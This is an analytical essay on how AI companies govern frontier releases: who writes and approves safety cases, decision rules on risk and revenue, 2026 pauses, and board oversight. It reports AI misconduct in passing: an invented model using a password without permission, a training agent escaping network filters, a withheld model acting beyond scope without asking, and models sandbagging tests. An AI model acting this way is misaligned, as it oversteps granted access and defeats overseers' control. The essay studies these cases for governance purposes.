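| | OpenAI, releases | OpenAI, large training runs | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who drafts | Staff; no team named | Not stated, but the leaders of the run answer for the case | Staff experts | Not stated |
| Who recommends | Safety Advisory Group | No separate adviser | No separate adviser; internal critics comment on the draft | Not stated |
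| Who decides | Chief executive or a designated person | Research lead or vice president, head of safety and chief scientist, each with a veto | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer together | Launch Review forum for releases; one or more councils for response plans |
| Who appoints the recommenders | Chief executive or a designated person | Does not apply | Not stated for the critics | Not stated |
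| Does the company name the members? | Not in the framework | By job title only | It has named the officer, but not the critics | It has named the councils' leaders, but not the forum's members |
| Does it record dissent? | The group's reasoning, but not necessarily individual dissent | The guidelines call for it | Yes, with the report | Not stated |

### One executive, two signatures or a vote

The companies' procedures resemble three standard designs: one accountable executive, two people who must both sign, and a committee that votes. To compare them using invented numbers, suppose that any senior person, acting alone, would approve an unsafe release 30% of the time and refuse a safe one 10% of the time.

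Suppose each person, judging independently, would approve 30% of unsafe releases and refuse 10% of safe ones. A chief executive deciding alone makes both mistakes at those rates. Two people who must both sign approve only 9% of unsafe releases (0.3 × 0.3) but refuse 19% of safe ones, because either can block a release. A committee of five that votes by majority approves about 16% of unsafe releases and refuses less than 1% of safe ones. If three people each hold a veto, as in OpenAI's guidelines for training, the figures are about 3% and 27%.

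On these numbers, requiring signatures protects best against unsafe releases, while a committee best balances that risk against needless delay. If the worst outcome of an unsafe release is a brief disruption for customers, the committee looks better. If it is a catastrophe, needless delay is by far the less harmful mistake, and it makes sense to require two or three signatures. A company could reasonably use a committee vote for ordinary releases and signatures for models above a capability threshold.

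However, the calculation depends on the signatories judging independently. If the second signatory approves nine in ten of the unsafe releases that the first has approved, the 9% becomes 27%, and the second signature adds almost no protection. Committees have the same weakness if members wait to hear what the most senior person thinks. The calculation also leaves out how each design affects the people in it.

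A single executive can act quickly and knows they will take the blame. OpenAI's framework also makes the person who decides responsible for resourcing the safeguards, so a chief executive who wants a release has to find the staff and chips to make it safe. The design fails when that executive, or whoever they hand the decision to, is under the most commercial pressure of anyone. OpenAI employees told The New York Times that Greg Brockman, the president, and Dane Stuckey, the chief information security officer, made many of the day-to-day security decisions, and that Altman was not closely involved. Their account appears in DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. PYMNTS reported in July that Brockman was taking over the ChatGPT product business.

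Security decisions are separate from release decisions, and it isn't public whom Altman designates for release decisions. The framework doesn't prevent that person from being the executive who runs the product, though adding one sentence to it would.

Requiring two signatures means the first person must persuade someone else, which usually involves writing the argument down. This check fails when the second person owes their job to the first, or when each signs because they rely on the other to have checked. Anthropic could reduce the first risk by requiring the board's consent to remove the Responsible Scaling Officer. To reduce the second, each signatory could state which parts of the evidence they personally examined.

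A committee brings in more kinds of expertise than a single decision-maker and is harder to lobby. When a committee fails, it is usually because nobody feels responsible for the result. Google doesn't say whether its Launch Review forum votes or whether somebody signs off on the decision. To avoid this failure, a committee can have members submit written votes before they discuss the case, so that the junior specialist doesn't simply follow the vice president. It can also name a chair who answers for the outcome, and it should keep a record of the losing votes.

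### What makes the written case trustworthy

In every design, the deciders read the same document. If it is wrong, they will mostly repeat its error, whether the decision requires two signatures or five votes.

Safety cases are meant to make errors easier to find. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, call them "structured, defensible arguments", and their structure separates them from ordinary reports. The writer breaks one overall claim into smaller claims that together would establish it, and attaches evidence to each. A reader who doubts the conclusion can look for the weakest part of the argument.

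For Heron, the invented model that is close to a hacking threshold, the overall claim might be that releasing it to vetted customers won't lead to serious attacks. OpenAI's framework suggests three supporting claims for a case like this: attackers can't get harmful help because the model refuses and is hard to trick, monitors would catch abuse before it did unacceptable damage, and the people with access are trustworthy.

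Each claim needs its own test. For the first, a company can pay outsiders to find tricks that get past the refusals. For the second, it can measure how long staff take to close a known loophole, and for the third, it can have testers try to open accounts under false identities. If a report contains only the claim that "strong safeguards are in place", a leader can skip all of these tests.

A well-structured case can still hide a poor argument, because whoever writes the case chooses its claims. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz welcomed OpenAI's guidelines but worried about their reliance on enumeration. A list of foreseen dangers is little help in identifying dangers that nobody thought to list. One test in OpenAI's own framework is whether "all plausible known" routes to harm have been covered, and agents building a message board on an internal service was not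 an obvious danger to list.

### Who writes it

The people who draft the case should not report to whoever is responsible for the launch. Otherwise the person who wants the release also reviews their work and sets their pay and headcount.

This is why OpenAI's reorganisation of its catastrophic-risk work attracted so much attention. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that the company had disbanded the team responsible for that work, called Preparedness, at the end of July. An OpenAI spokesperson told TNW on 18 August, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said that research leaders for hacking, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

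Neither side disputes that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for separate subjects, and TNW found no sign that anyone had lost a job. The team's former head, Dylan Scandinaro, who had joined from Anthropic in February, moved to work on the implications of AI that improves itself. The two sides disagree about whether the team still exists or has been disbanded, leaving several specialists with the same boss.

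A decent argument for the change is that warnings can pile up unread in a central risk team, while specialists who sit with engineers see problems sooner. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, made a similar case for the July reorganisation, saying that safety work should have an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models and launches.

The argument against it is that a model's dangers don't divide neatly by subject. A model that is fairly good at hacking and fairly good at working alone for days may be more dangerous than either score implies, and somebody has to assess the two together. TNW wrote that no single team now has the whole picture. The Safety Advisory Group could do that job, but its members have other work and it relies on what the specialists send it. OpenAI could settle much of this by saying who compiles the Capabilities and Safeguards Reports, and whether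 that person's manager is also responsible for shipping the model.

The September guidelines approach incentives differently. According to IT之家, leaders in charge of a training run should be accountable for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and this should count in their performance reviews. That gives research managers a personal reason to care about safety, but also a reason to describe a serious incident as minor. The rating should therefore depend on whether they reported problems promptly, not on how few they had.

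### Time to write it

A rushed author tends to reuse the last report and update the numbers. David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI published with its major launches, resigned in the autumn of 2026 and explained why in The Atlantic on 3 October. Robinson had spent three and a half years at the company and overseen the reports for 12 launches, according to The News' *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. Robinson had also led the drafting of the current *Preparedness Framework*, according to the Israeli newspaper Globes.

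Robinson wrote in an essay that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" and fails to take the care needed. Mint's *'No place to grow artificial minds'* quotes the essay at length. The essay criticizes a culture that starts from optimism about solving problems as they arise, and Robinson doubts that new rules alone would fix it. The essay proposes that AI companies draw on the safety expertise of fields such as nuclear power and aviation, where backup systems keep one person's mistake from becoming a disaster. It also calls for new science to make sure that more capable models choose safely when nobody is watching. OpenAI replied that it was working with more outside evaluators and that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

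Robinson worked under the deadlines and is a strong witness on the pace of work. The quoted passages don't identify a report that was wrong because time ran out, which would be stronger evidence. Other evidence supports Robinson's account. Chen told staff in a July memo that OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence" and that release cycles had "come down greatly". OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra less than a month after releasing GPT-6 Astra. The New York Times reported that, months before the Hugging Face breach, two employees raised worries about monitoring during tests, and executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time.

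The cancellation also counts in OpenAI's favour. Testers had enough time to find that the model had regressed from its predecessor, and leadership acted on the finding. Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business. If so, the short cycle didn't prevent a sound decision in this instance, but testers may have missed problems in the models that did ship.

Anthropic's three-month testing cycle, which it later lengthened, shows that a deadline set for safety can still make the tests worse. In its 2024 review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic said it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and that the delay had produced better tests. Some of its evaluations had also left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Leaving these out makes a model look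 weaker, and therefore safer, than it is. The internal report disclosed the omission, so its readers could allow for it.

OpenAI's framework calls for work on safeguards to start as soon as a model looks likely to cross a threshold, before anyone has formally decided that it has. Companies could likewise start drafting the written case when training begins, so that it can record predictions. Wrong predictions are informative, so leaders should be told if the drafters expected a model to fail a hacking test that it then passed.

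### Dissent and confidence

Advisory groups usually argue before they agree, and the argument is often more useful to the person deciding than the agreement. OpenAI's training guidelines include a heading for dissents, which Mowshowitz lists alongside "pre-mortems". In a pre-mortem, people imagine that a project has already failed and write down the most likely reasons. The exercise is useful partly because cautious staff can voice doubts without accusing anyone.

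A pre-mortem describes what might go wrong, so it can't replace a real dissent, which is a named person's view that the company should not proceed. The decider should receive the dissent unedited, with a written reply from the drafters. The person whose conclusion it disputes should not summarise it.

The case should also state how confident its authors are in each claim. Heron used a password without permission in 6 of 300 trial tasks, and a summary would probably give the rate as 2%. With so few trials, the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 1% to about 4%. If customers run 100,000 similar tasks a day, that range means roughly 900 to 4,300 incidents a day.

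Statistical ranges cover only part of the uncertainty. A model may perform differently in a test than it would with a determined expert using it, and OpenAI's framework sensibly treats any single test of a model's abilities as a lower bound. For models that deliberately underperform in tests, the framework calls for a cautious upper estimate. Leaders who read only a score won't know whether it is a lower bound or an upper estimate.

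Some of the judgement can't be put into numbers. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but wrote that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like. That admission is more useful to a decider than a bare "below threshold", though it is uncomfortable to publish about a model already on sale. Anthropic had also committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, so the case for Opus 4.6 did not rest on that doubtful judgement alone.

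## How leaders weigh safety against revenue, speed and capability

A good safety case gives a chief executive an estimate of the risk and a sense of how far to trust it, but the executive still has to decide how much risk is too much. Suppose the safety case for Heron, the invented model near a hacking threshold, includes a small probability of a serious attack and an estimate that six more weeks of work would roughly halve it. The executive would have to weigh that reduction against six weeks of sales.

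AI developers have written down four rules for weighing safety against revenue, speed and capability, and a company can follow more than one at a time. The rules differ mainly in which factors leaders may consider.

### Four decision rules

The simplest approach is a fixed ceiling, where the company decides in advance how much risk it will accept and stays below that level, regardless of the consequences of delay or what its rivals do. Anthropic's policy set such a ceiling until February 2026. Williams and Freund quote its promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without "safety and security measures that will keep risks below acceptable levels". OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) similarly requires a model at the High level to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it is released.

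Defenders of ceilings point out that engineers learn early from them what they have to build. Anthropic credits its old policy with pushing it to develop better classifiers, which screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content. Outsiders also have reason to believe that the danger is real when a company loses money by pausing at a limit it announced beforehand.

Neither company put a number on its ceiling, so leaders have to decide what "acceptable" and "sufficiently" mean when a launch is already close. Anthropic found it hard even to tell whether a model had reached the level at which stricter protections began. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. The company supported a longer laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take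 so long that stronger models are released before the studies finish.

Marginal risk is the risk that a company's model adds to the risk that rivals' models already pose. The argument is that if an attacker can get the same help elsewhere, holding a model back protects almost nobody and sends customers to a competitor who may be less careful. Anthropic describes this argument as keeping in mind "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* similarly allows the company to adjust its requirements when another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI acknowledges the change publicly.

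That defence is reasonable for misuse, where one model can substitute for another, but it works badly for models that misbehave on their own. An agent that breaks out of a test at one company does damage whether or not a rival's agent does the same, so those risks add up. The word "unavoidably" is also questionable, because a rival's risk is avoidable if a law or an agreement could reduce it.

The third rule requires leaders to compare risks and benefits in writing and explain why a risk is worth taking. Anthropic's Risk Reports must explain whether "the identified risks are justified by corresponding benefits". The argument for this rule is that every release carries some risk, so a company that releases anything is already making the comparison, and staff can dispute it more easily when it is written down.

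This process is weak because the same people estimate both the risks and the benefits. They hear from customers every day but have never seen a catastrophe. When Anthropic relies on a marginal argument, the benefits it weighs may include its own ability to contribute to safety research and policy. Revenue pays for that research, so the company can argue that almost any profitable release is somewhat good for safety.

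The charter of OpenAI's operating company, which dates from a restructuring in October 2025, also has a mission-only rule for safety and security issues. On these issues, directors may consider only the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not the "pecuniary interests" of stockholders. Public benefit corporations normally ask directors to balance the two. Supporters of the rule can say that it keeps financial arguments, which have the most powerful advocates, out of safety decisions. It also protects a director who votes for an expensive delay from investors who think their financial interests should have counted.

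This rule limits what directors may consider but doesn't tell them how much safety is enough, so they still need one of the others. It also applies only once somebody has classed a decision as a safety issue, and a launch date can easily look like a commercial matter. Directors can also count commercial success as part of the mission. OpenAI argues that commercial competition widens users' choices and limits the concentration of power, and a director who believes that can vote against a delay without mentioning stockholders.

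### One decision under each rule

The numbers in this example are invented. A company's new model would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe over the next year, and the company's limit is 1 in 2,000. Rivals' models already pose a risk of 0.9 in 1,000. Delaying the launch by a month would cost $500 million and halve the new model's risk.

Under the fixed ceiling, the company must delay regardless of the $500 million, because the risk is twice the limit. A month's work brings it down to exactly the limit.

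To compare risks with benefits, a leader has to put a dollar value on the catastrophe. The delay lowers the probability of catastrophe by 0.5 in 1,000, so it is worth 0.0005 times the harm, or more than $500 million if the harm exceeds $1 trillion.

Under marginal reasoning, leaders count only the risk their model adds to the risk from models already on sale. If attackers use whichever model is easiest to abuse, the world faces the risk of the most dangerous model on sale. For example, launching now would raise that risk from 0.9 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000, while launching a safer model, with a risk of 0.5 in 1,000, a month later would leave it at 0.9 in 1,000. The delay would therefore avert a risk of only 0.1 in 1,000, and would be worth its cost only if the harm exceeded $5 trillion.

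The table gives the decision for three sizes of catastrophe, with the value of the delay in brackets. If leaders value a life at $10 million, the columns correspond to 50,000, 300,000 and 7 million deaths. The last is close to the number of Covid-19 deaths governments have reported.

| What the leaders count | Harm of $500 billion | Harm of $3 trillion | Harm of $70 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the risk exceeds the ceiling | Delay | Delay | Delay |
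| All of the model's own risk | Release ($250 million) | Delay ($1.5 billion) | Delay ($35 billion) |
| Only the risk added to rivals' | Release ($50 million) | Release ($300 million) | Delay ($7 billion) |

At $3 trillion, the two ways of counting give opposite answers from the same evidence. The paper for the chief executive should therefore include both figures, because giving only one would effectively make the decision for them.

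Even the figures in the last column depend on how much risk rivals' models pose. If that risk were 0.999 in 1,000, the added risk would be one in a million and the delay would be worth only $70 million. A company that counted only the added risk would then favour launching immediately, even with seven million lives at stake.

Under the mission-only rule, directors would ignore any part of the $500 million that stockholders would lose. They would ask how much a month without the model would harm everyone else, such as security staff who could have used it to find and fix flaws. That harm might be large or trivial, and the finance department would have no figure for it.

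The rule matters because the company doesn't bear most of the harm. A company worth $1 trillion can't lose more than that. For its owners, avoiding a 0.5 in 1,000 chance of losing everything is worth $500 million, exactly what the delay costs. They would have no financial reason to prefer waiting, even if the catastrophe cost the rest of the world many times more.

### When every company reasons marginally

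Now suppose that three companies each have a new model with a 1 in 1,000 risk of catastrophe, and each could halve that risk by waiting a month at a cost of $500 million. If one company waits, the other two will still launch, so attackers will have a model with the original risk and the delay won't reduce the danger. However terrible the catastrophe, waiting alone is never worth the money, so all three launch.

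If all three companies had waited, the risk would have fallen to 0.5 in 1,000 at a combined cost of $1.5 billion, which is worth paying if the harm would exceed $3 trillion. Each company did its arithmetic correctly, but together they passed up that reduction in risk.

Marginal reasoning can also let total risk creep upwards. If each launch adds 0.1 in 1,000 to the world's risk, and each company treats the current level as its starting point, nine launches would double the total from 0.9 to 1.8 in 1,000.

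A company can keep its risk baseline from creeping up by fixing it, for example by always measuring against the level of risk on a set date. As a partial safeguard, Anthropic has committed to saying when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk others pose. Readers of its Risk Reports should then at least learn that the total risk is high, though disclosure doesn't get three companies to wait at the same time.

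### Anthropic stops promising to act alone

Anthropic gave this collective-action problem as its main reason for rewriting its policy in February 2026. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. The company conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

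The 2023 policy rested on the hope that other companies and governments would follow Anthropic's example. Anthropic expected to meet its own limits, then use the evidence it gathered at each threshold to persuade them. This partly worked, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. But the evidence was ambiguous, and governments moved slowly.

The later safeguards also looked too hard for any one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cites a RAND report that called the strongest level of protection against model theft "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its later safeguards loosely enough to meet them, but it wrote that this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

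Anthropic split its commitments in two. Whatever its rivals do, it commits to keep its protections against chemical and biological misuse at least as strong as they are now, and to publish Risk Reports and a roadmap of safety goals. It turned the stricter measures into recommendations for the whole industry, and says it "cannot commit to following" them alone.

Anthropic's old promise was weaker than many readers had assumed. The 2023 version let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" involving a reckless rival. From October 2024, it could do so whenever another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protections. Williams and Freund say the main change is that Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals were lax, whereas it now starts with weaker ones and adds more if rivals do or if it has a clear lead.

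Critics replied that the promise had been useful even if Anthropic might never have kept it, because breaking a public commitment to pause would have brought scrutiny. Williams and Freund argue that there won't be the same alarm if Anthropic finds the risk too high in a Risk Report and justifies the release anyway. They also worry that other companies will weaken their own frameworks and cite Anthropic's example. They say that if the problem really is collective, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation than it is.

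Williams and Freund were still mildly in favour of Anthropic openly dropping the promise. They reasoned that the alternatives were to keep it and fall behind, or to keep it and use the escape clause, which would have given the company a reason to argue that its added risk was small even when it wasn't. This is a persuasive case for honesty, but a less persuasive one for the particular commitments Anthropic kept, which could have been stronger without depending on rivals.

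### The commitments in Appendix A

Appendix A of the current policy sets out what Anthropic will do in response to its competitors, in three scenarios.

If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it either has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or loses its lead.

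If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can make that strong argument, it will match or exceed their overall risk reduction. It will also delay if needed to do this.

If a single competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but it doesn't promise to delay.

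The list omits the scenario Anthropic says it fears, in which a careless rival is close behind. In that case, Anthropic does not promise to delay and states only that it would "strongly consider pausing". This may well be the usual situation, since several leading developers are a few months apart. If a marginal-risk argument plays a major role in the decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the Risk Report.

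Anthropic's two promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automating research. A model that greatly helped people make biological weapons wouldn't trigger either promise. The promises also depend on what Anthropic knows about its rivals' safeguards, and the company expects that in many cases it won't have enough information to tell which scenario applies.

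The word "all" is the weakest part of the second scenario, because one careless developer could release Anthropic from the promise. The critical newsletter essay *Same Song, New Ticker* recalls that Tech Trenches made the same objection in June to an Anthropic slowdown pledge that applied only if every rival joined in, calling it "a pledge that never has to be kept". A promise to match most of the leading developers would be harder to escape and would still protect Anthropic from being the only one to wait.

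### What OpenAI gave up in August and September

OpenAI's choices in 2026 are the best evidence of what its leaders do when following a rule means giving something up. The August pause tested the company's ceiling. OpenAI stopped some reinforcement learning and halted research-cluster work that let frontier models run code or use tools with internet access. It then cleared each workload individually.

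The largest training run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). On 1 September the company confirmed that Astra was Critical and declared its safeguards good enough for release, 25 days after first determining that the model might be at that level.

OpenAI based that judgement on improvements over the previous model. In tests of tricks for getting forbidden hacking help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also set traps in very hard tasks to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the problem. Without its production safeguards, Sol tried to in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. These are large gains, but OpenAI published no minimum acceptable score, so readers have to take its word that 91.5%, along with the other layers of protection, is "sufficiently" safe.

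OpenAI also accepted drawbacks for its customers. It expected the new checks to interrupt some legitimate work, and it initially limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. The financial cost of the August pause is unknown. The length of the delay to the release is also unknown, because OpenAI mentions delays to "parts of Astra's development and release" without giving the original dates.

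OpenAI's second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, halted training and evaluation of its most capable models after an agent in training found a gap in the network filters and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI said it would not restart the affected run, even though the run's reward system already penalised such escapes. The computing time spent on it is presumably lost. ChatGPT and the paid service for developers carried on as normal, so the pause slowed work on future models more than it reduced current sales.

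OpenAI said in November that the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it has to make such safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories hold themselves to comparable standards. Each company in the three-company example faces the same uncertainty, and in this case OpenAI chose to wait. It hasn't quantified the disadvantage, and outsiders can't do so without knowing the size of the runs.

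### The withheld model

On 28 September, while that pause was still in force, OpenAI announced that it was withholding GPT-6.1 Astra, which it treated as a separate case. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported that Saachi Jain described a trade-off between "staying within scope" and "avoiding laziness" when a task becomes difficult. The new model was better at avoiding laziness but worse at staying within scope. It would go ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

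OpenAI applied a minimum standard, and the gain in persistence did not justify an exemption. If OpenAI had simply weighed benefits against risks, the extra persistence could have offset some of the disobedience.

Withholding the model was a real but limited sacrifice for OpenAI. GPT-6 Astra was still on sale, and OpenAI hoped to reuse the withheld model's base, the version before reinforcement learning, for later models. But OpenAI was arguably behind when it held back the upgrade. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 six days earlier, and Mowshowitz judged that Anthropic had a clear edge among the strongest models.

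Associated Press (2026) called the decision a delay, while The Wall Street Journal wrote that OpenAI was scrapping the release. OpenAI's statements in these reports included no test scores, pass mark or estimate of lost revenue. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", which sounds like a narrow miss, but outsiders can't check this. A company that wants credit for such decisions could publish the pass mark before the next launch.

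### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic made a comparable choice in November, when it delayed the start of pretraining for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, chief executive Dario Amodei called six weeks substantial because leading US companies are often only a few months apart.

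Scripps News reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models, and that Amodei wrote of "costly delays". Amodei said no incident had prompted the change in the training schedule.

Nothing in Appendix A obviously required any of this. Together with OpenAI's pauses, Anthropic's delay is some evidence against the strongest form of the collective-action argument, since two close rivals each slowed down without a guarantee from the other. But these delays lasted weeks, and the argument is mainly about long ones. Amodei still considers a general pause in AI development "infeasible and undesirable", though KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* also quotes a promise to stop if Anthropic came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely.

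Tech Trenches is sceptical because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see pretraining begin, and most voluntary delays are similarly hard to verify. The newsletter's author accepts that there was some delay, because the company disclosed one of "more than a month" in its share-offering document, where a false statement carries legal risk. But the products that earn money now arrived on time. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

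Anthropic probably gave up more in an earlier decision, when it held back its Mythos model from February to June. Amodei later estimated that the delay used up much of a lead of several months. Mowshowitz, who follows these choices closely, writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the company sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the near term, and sometimes doesn't. He adds that by competing at the frontier to set a good example, Anthropic also draws its rivals into a faster race.

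### Budgets

Leaders also trade safety against capability whenever they divide chips and staff between teams, usually without a formal review. A safety team that gets half the computing power it asked for will run fewer tests, and the reason won't appear in any launch decision.

The best-known attempt to decide in advance how much computing power safety work would get failed. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to Superalignment, a new team formed to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024. Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that leadership had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that the team had never received close to 20%. Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, said when he left that it had struggled to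 get computing power.

The pledge's wording was a problem even before OpenAI broke the promise. It covered 20% of the computing capacity OpenAI had in July 2023. If capacity grew tenfold in four years, to use a hypothetical rate, that would be only 2% of the final amount. The pledge also set no yearly instalments, so for a long time leadership could say that the chips were still to come.

Staff moves are harder to defer. Mathur reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security projects, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. They would otherwise have been making the next model more capable, so Anthropic is giving up some speed for safety. In August OpenAI made a smaller trade-off of the same kind while rebuilding its research systems. It moved safety and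 alignment work to the new secure environments first, and other research had to wait.

Williams and Freund suggested that Anthropic commit to minimum staffing or spending for the goals in its safety roadmap. A minimum for computing power would need to be a share of current capacity, with an amount due each quarter. Someone other than the executive who allocates computing power should report any shortfall to the board.

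## What a board committee or trust can do

A report to the board helps only if the directors can act on it. OpenAI and Anthropic have each created a body meant to do better than an ordinary board. OpenAI's is the Safety and Security Committee of its nonprofit foundation. Anthropic's is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and elect some of its directors.

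A board committee or trust needs authority, information, independence and staff. In the case of Heron, the invented model that used a password without permission, it needs the authority to stop the launch or replace the people who insist on it. It needs to hear about the password before launch day, and not only from the chief executive who chose to ship. Its members need to be independent, because a member whom the chief executive can remove, or who gets richer when Heron sells, has a reason to believe a reassuring account of what happened. It also needs staff to read the 300 task logs, because part-time directors won't.

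A committee needs both information and a veto. Without information, it will approve everything because it never sees a reason to refuse, and without a veto, it can only complain or resign.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

The committee's authority rests largely on a memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025) on 27 October 2025. The attorney general supervises charities in the state, and OpenAI wanted the office not to object to the company's business becoming a public benefit corporation under the foundation's control.

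Under the memorandum, a contract between the company and the foundation must give the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can require safeguards, including a halt to a release, even when the model is within the company's own risk thresholds. Its chair must sit on the foundation's board and not on the company's, but may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees and receives the same information as the company's directors.

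The most valuable of these is the power to halt a release even when the model is below the capability thresholds. If management had wanted to ship GPT-6.1 Astra anyway, the committee could have stopped it without arguing about capability levels. The chief executive can overrule the Safety Advisory Group but not the committee.

The scope of the approval right is much less clear. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has not said publicly how it interprets "safety and security", so outsiders don't know which actions need approval. Restarting the hacking tests on 7 July looks like a safety decision in hindsight, but if staff regarded it as routine research, nobody would have thought to ask the committee. The memorandum puts "model development" within the committee's oversight, but the only drastic step it names is halting a release. It does not explicitly mention halting a training run.

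If management defied the committee, the foundation would have to use its power over the company's board. It alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. Those directors can replace the chief executive. The committee's formal authority is therefore strong, but enforcing it depends on the foundation's directors being willing to use their power.

### Two formal delays

The committee's chair is Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University. In November 2025 he declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, citing confidentiality. On 12 May 2026 he had to answer under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to testimony quoted in Not For Private Gain, the committee had "formally requested a delay of models" twice. On many other occasions, its requests for more data before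 a final review had also caused delays. Kolter said there had been no pushback.

This is the best public evidence that the committee does more than approve what it is shown, but it is thin. The quoted testimony doesn't identify the models, the reasons or the length of the delays, so a delay could have been as short as a two-day wait for a test result. The absence of pushback could mean that management respects the committee, or that the committee has only asked for things that were easy to give. Nobody outside OpenAI has seen what happens when the committee says no to a launch the chief executive badly wants.

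Informal delays may matter more than formal ones. A committee that says it can't finish its review without a particular result gets a delay without accusing anyone of recklessness, and management can supply the result instead of fighting the delay.

The testimony also came too early to help with the hardest cases. On the day Kolter testified, an agent in an OpenAI training run left the first note on what became the improvised message board. The Hugging Face breach, the August pause and the release of GPT-6 Astra all came later.

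### Shared directors and borrowed staff

When the Associated Press profiled Kolter, the committee had four members. Kolter was then the only foundation director without a seat on the company's board, so the other three sat on both. A director on both boards can vote for a product plan at one meeting and have to judge at the next whether it is too dangerous. Under the mission-only rule, such directors must ignore stockholders' interests in safety matters, but their earlier vote may still influence them.

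Even directors who serve only the foundation have a financial reason to avoid delays. Stokel-Walker (2026) notes in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* that the foundation owns 26% of the company, and Not For Private Gain values that stake at close to $200 billion. A delay that cut the company's value by a tenth would cost the foundation almost $20 billion that it could have spent on charitable work. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thinks the agreement is stronger than earlier proposals, but says of directors who serve on both boards that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

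OpenAI's response to these worries is mostly structural. It keeps the chair off the company's board and agreed that, within a year, a second director would serve only on the foundation's board. A majority of the company's directors must be independent of management. Directors who sit on both boards must take annual training in their separate duties, taught in part by the company's own chief compliance officer.

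In September 2026 Not For Private Gain complained that the second foundation-only director still hadn't been appointed. That month Paul Christiano joined the foundation's board and became a non-voting observer on the company's board, according to Stokel-Walker. Christiano is an AI alignment researcher who once worked at OpenAI and later led safety work at the US government's AI Safety Institute, so he can read a safety case more critically than most directors.

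Christiano's appointment to the foundation's board seems to keep the promise, though the memorandum's wording leaves some doubt. It calls for "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" to serve only on that board, which could mean that an existing director has to leave the company's board. Adding a newcomer doesn't reduce the number of people who sit on both boards. The appointment also doesn't put Christiano on the committee, where the expertise is needed. If he took a fifth seat there and the other members hadn't changed, directors who sit on both boards would still outnumber the others by three to two.

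Staffing should be the easiest problem to fix. Under an unusually generous clause, the company must give the foundation the people and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the foundation's board decides what is reasonable if the two disagree. Yet *Not For Private Gain* found no public evidence that the foundation had anyone dedicated to overseeing the company, although it had hired people for grant-making and general operations. The committee's members are all part-time.

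Borrowing company employees would only partly solve this, because they would expect to return to managers whose work they had criticised. The committee would do better to hire a handful of its own analysts, with access to test logs and incident records, and to have outside evaluators report to it directly. A foundation with a stake of that size could easily afford half a dozen salaries.

### How Anthropic's trust elects directors

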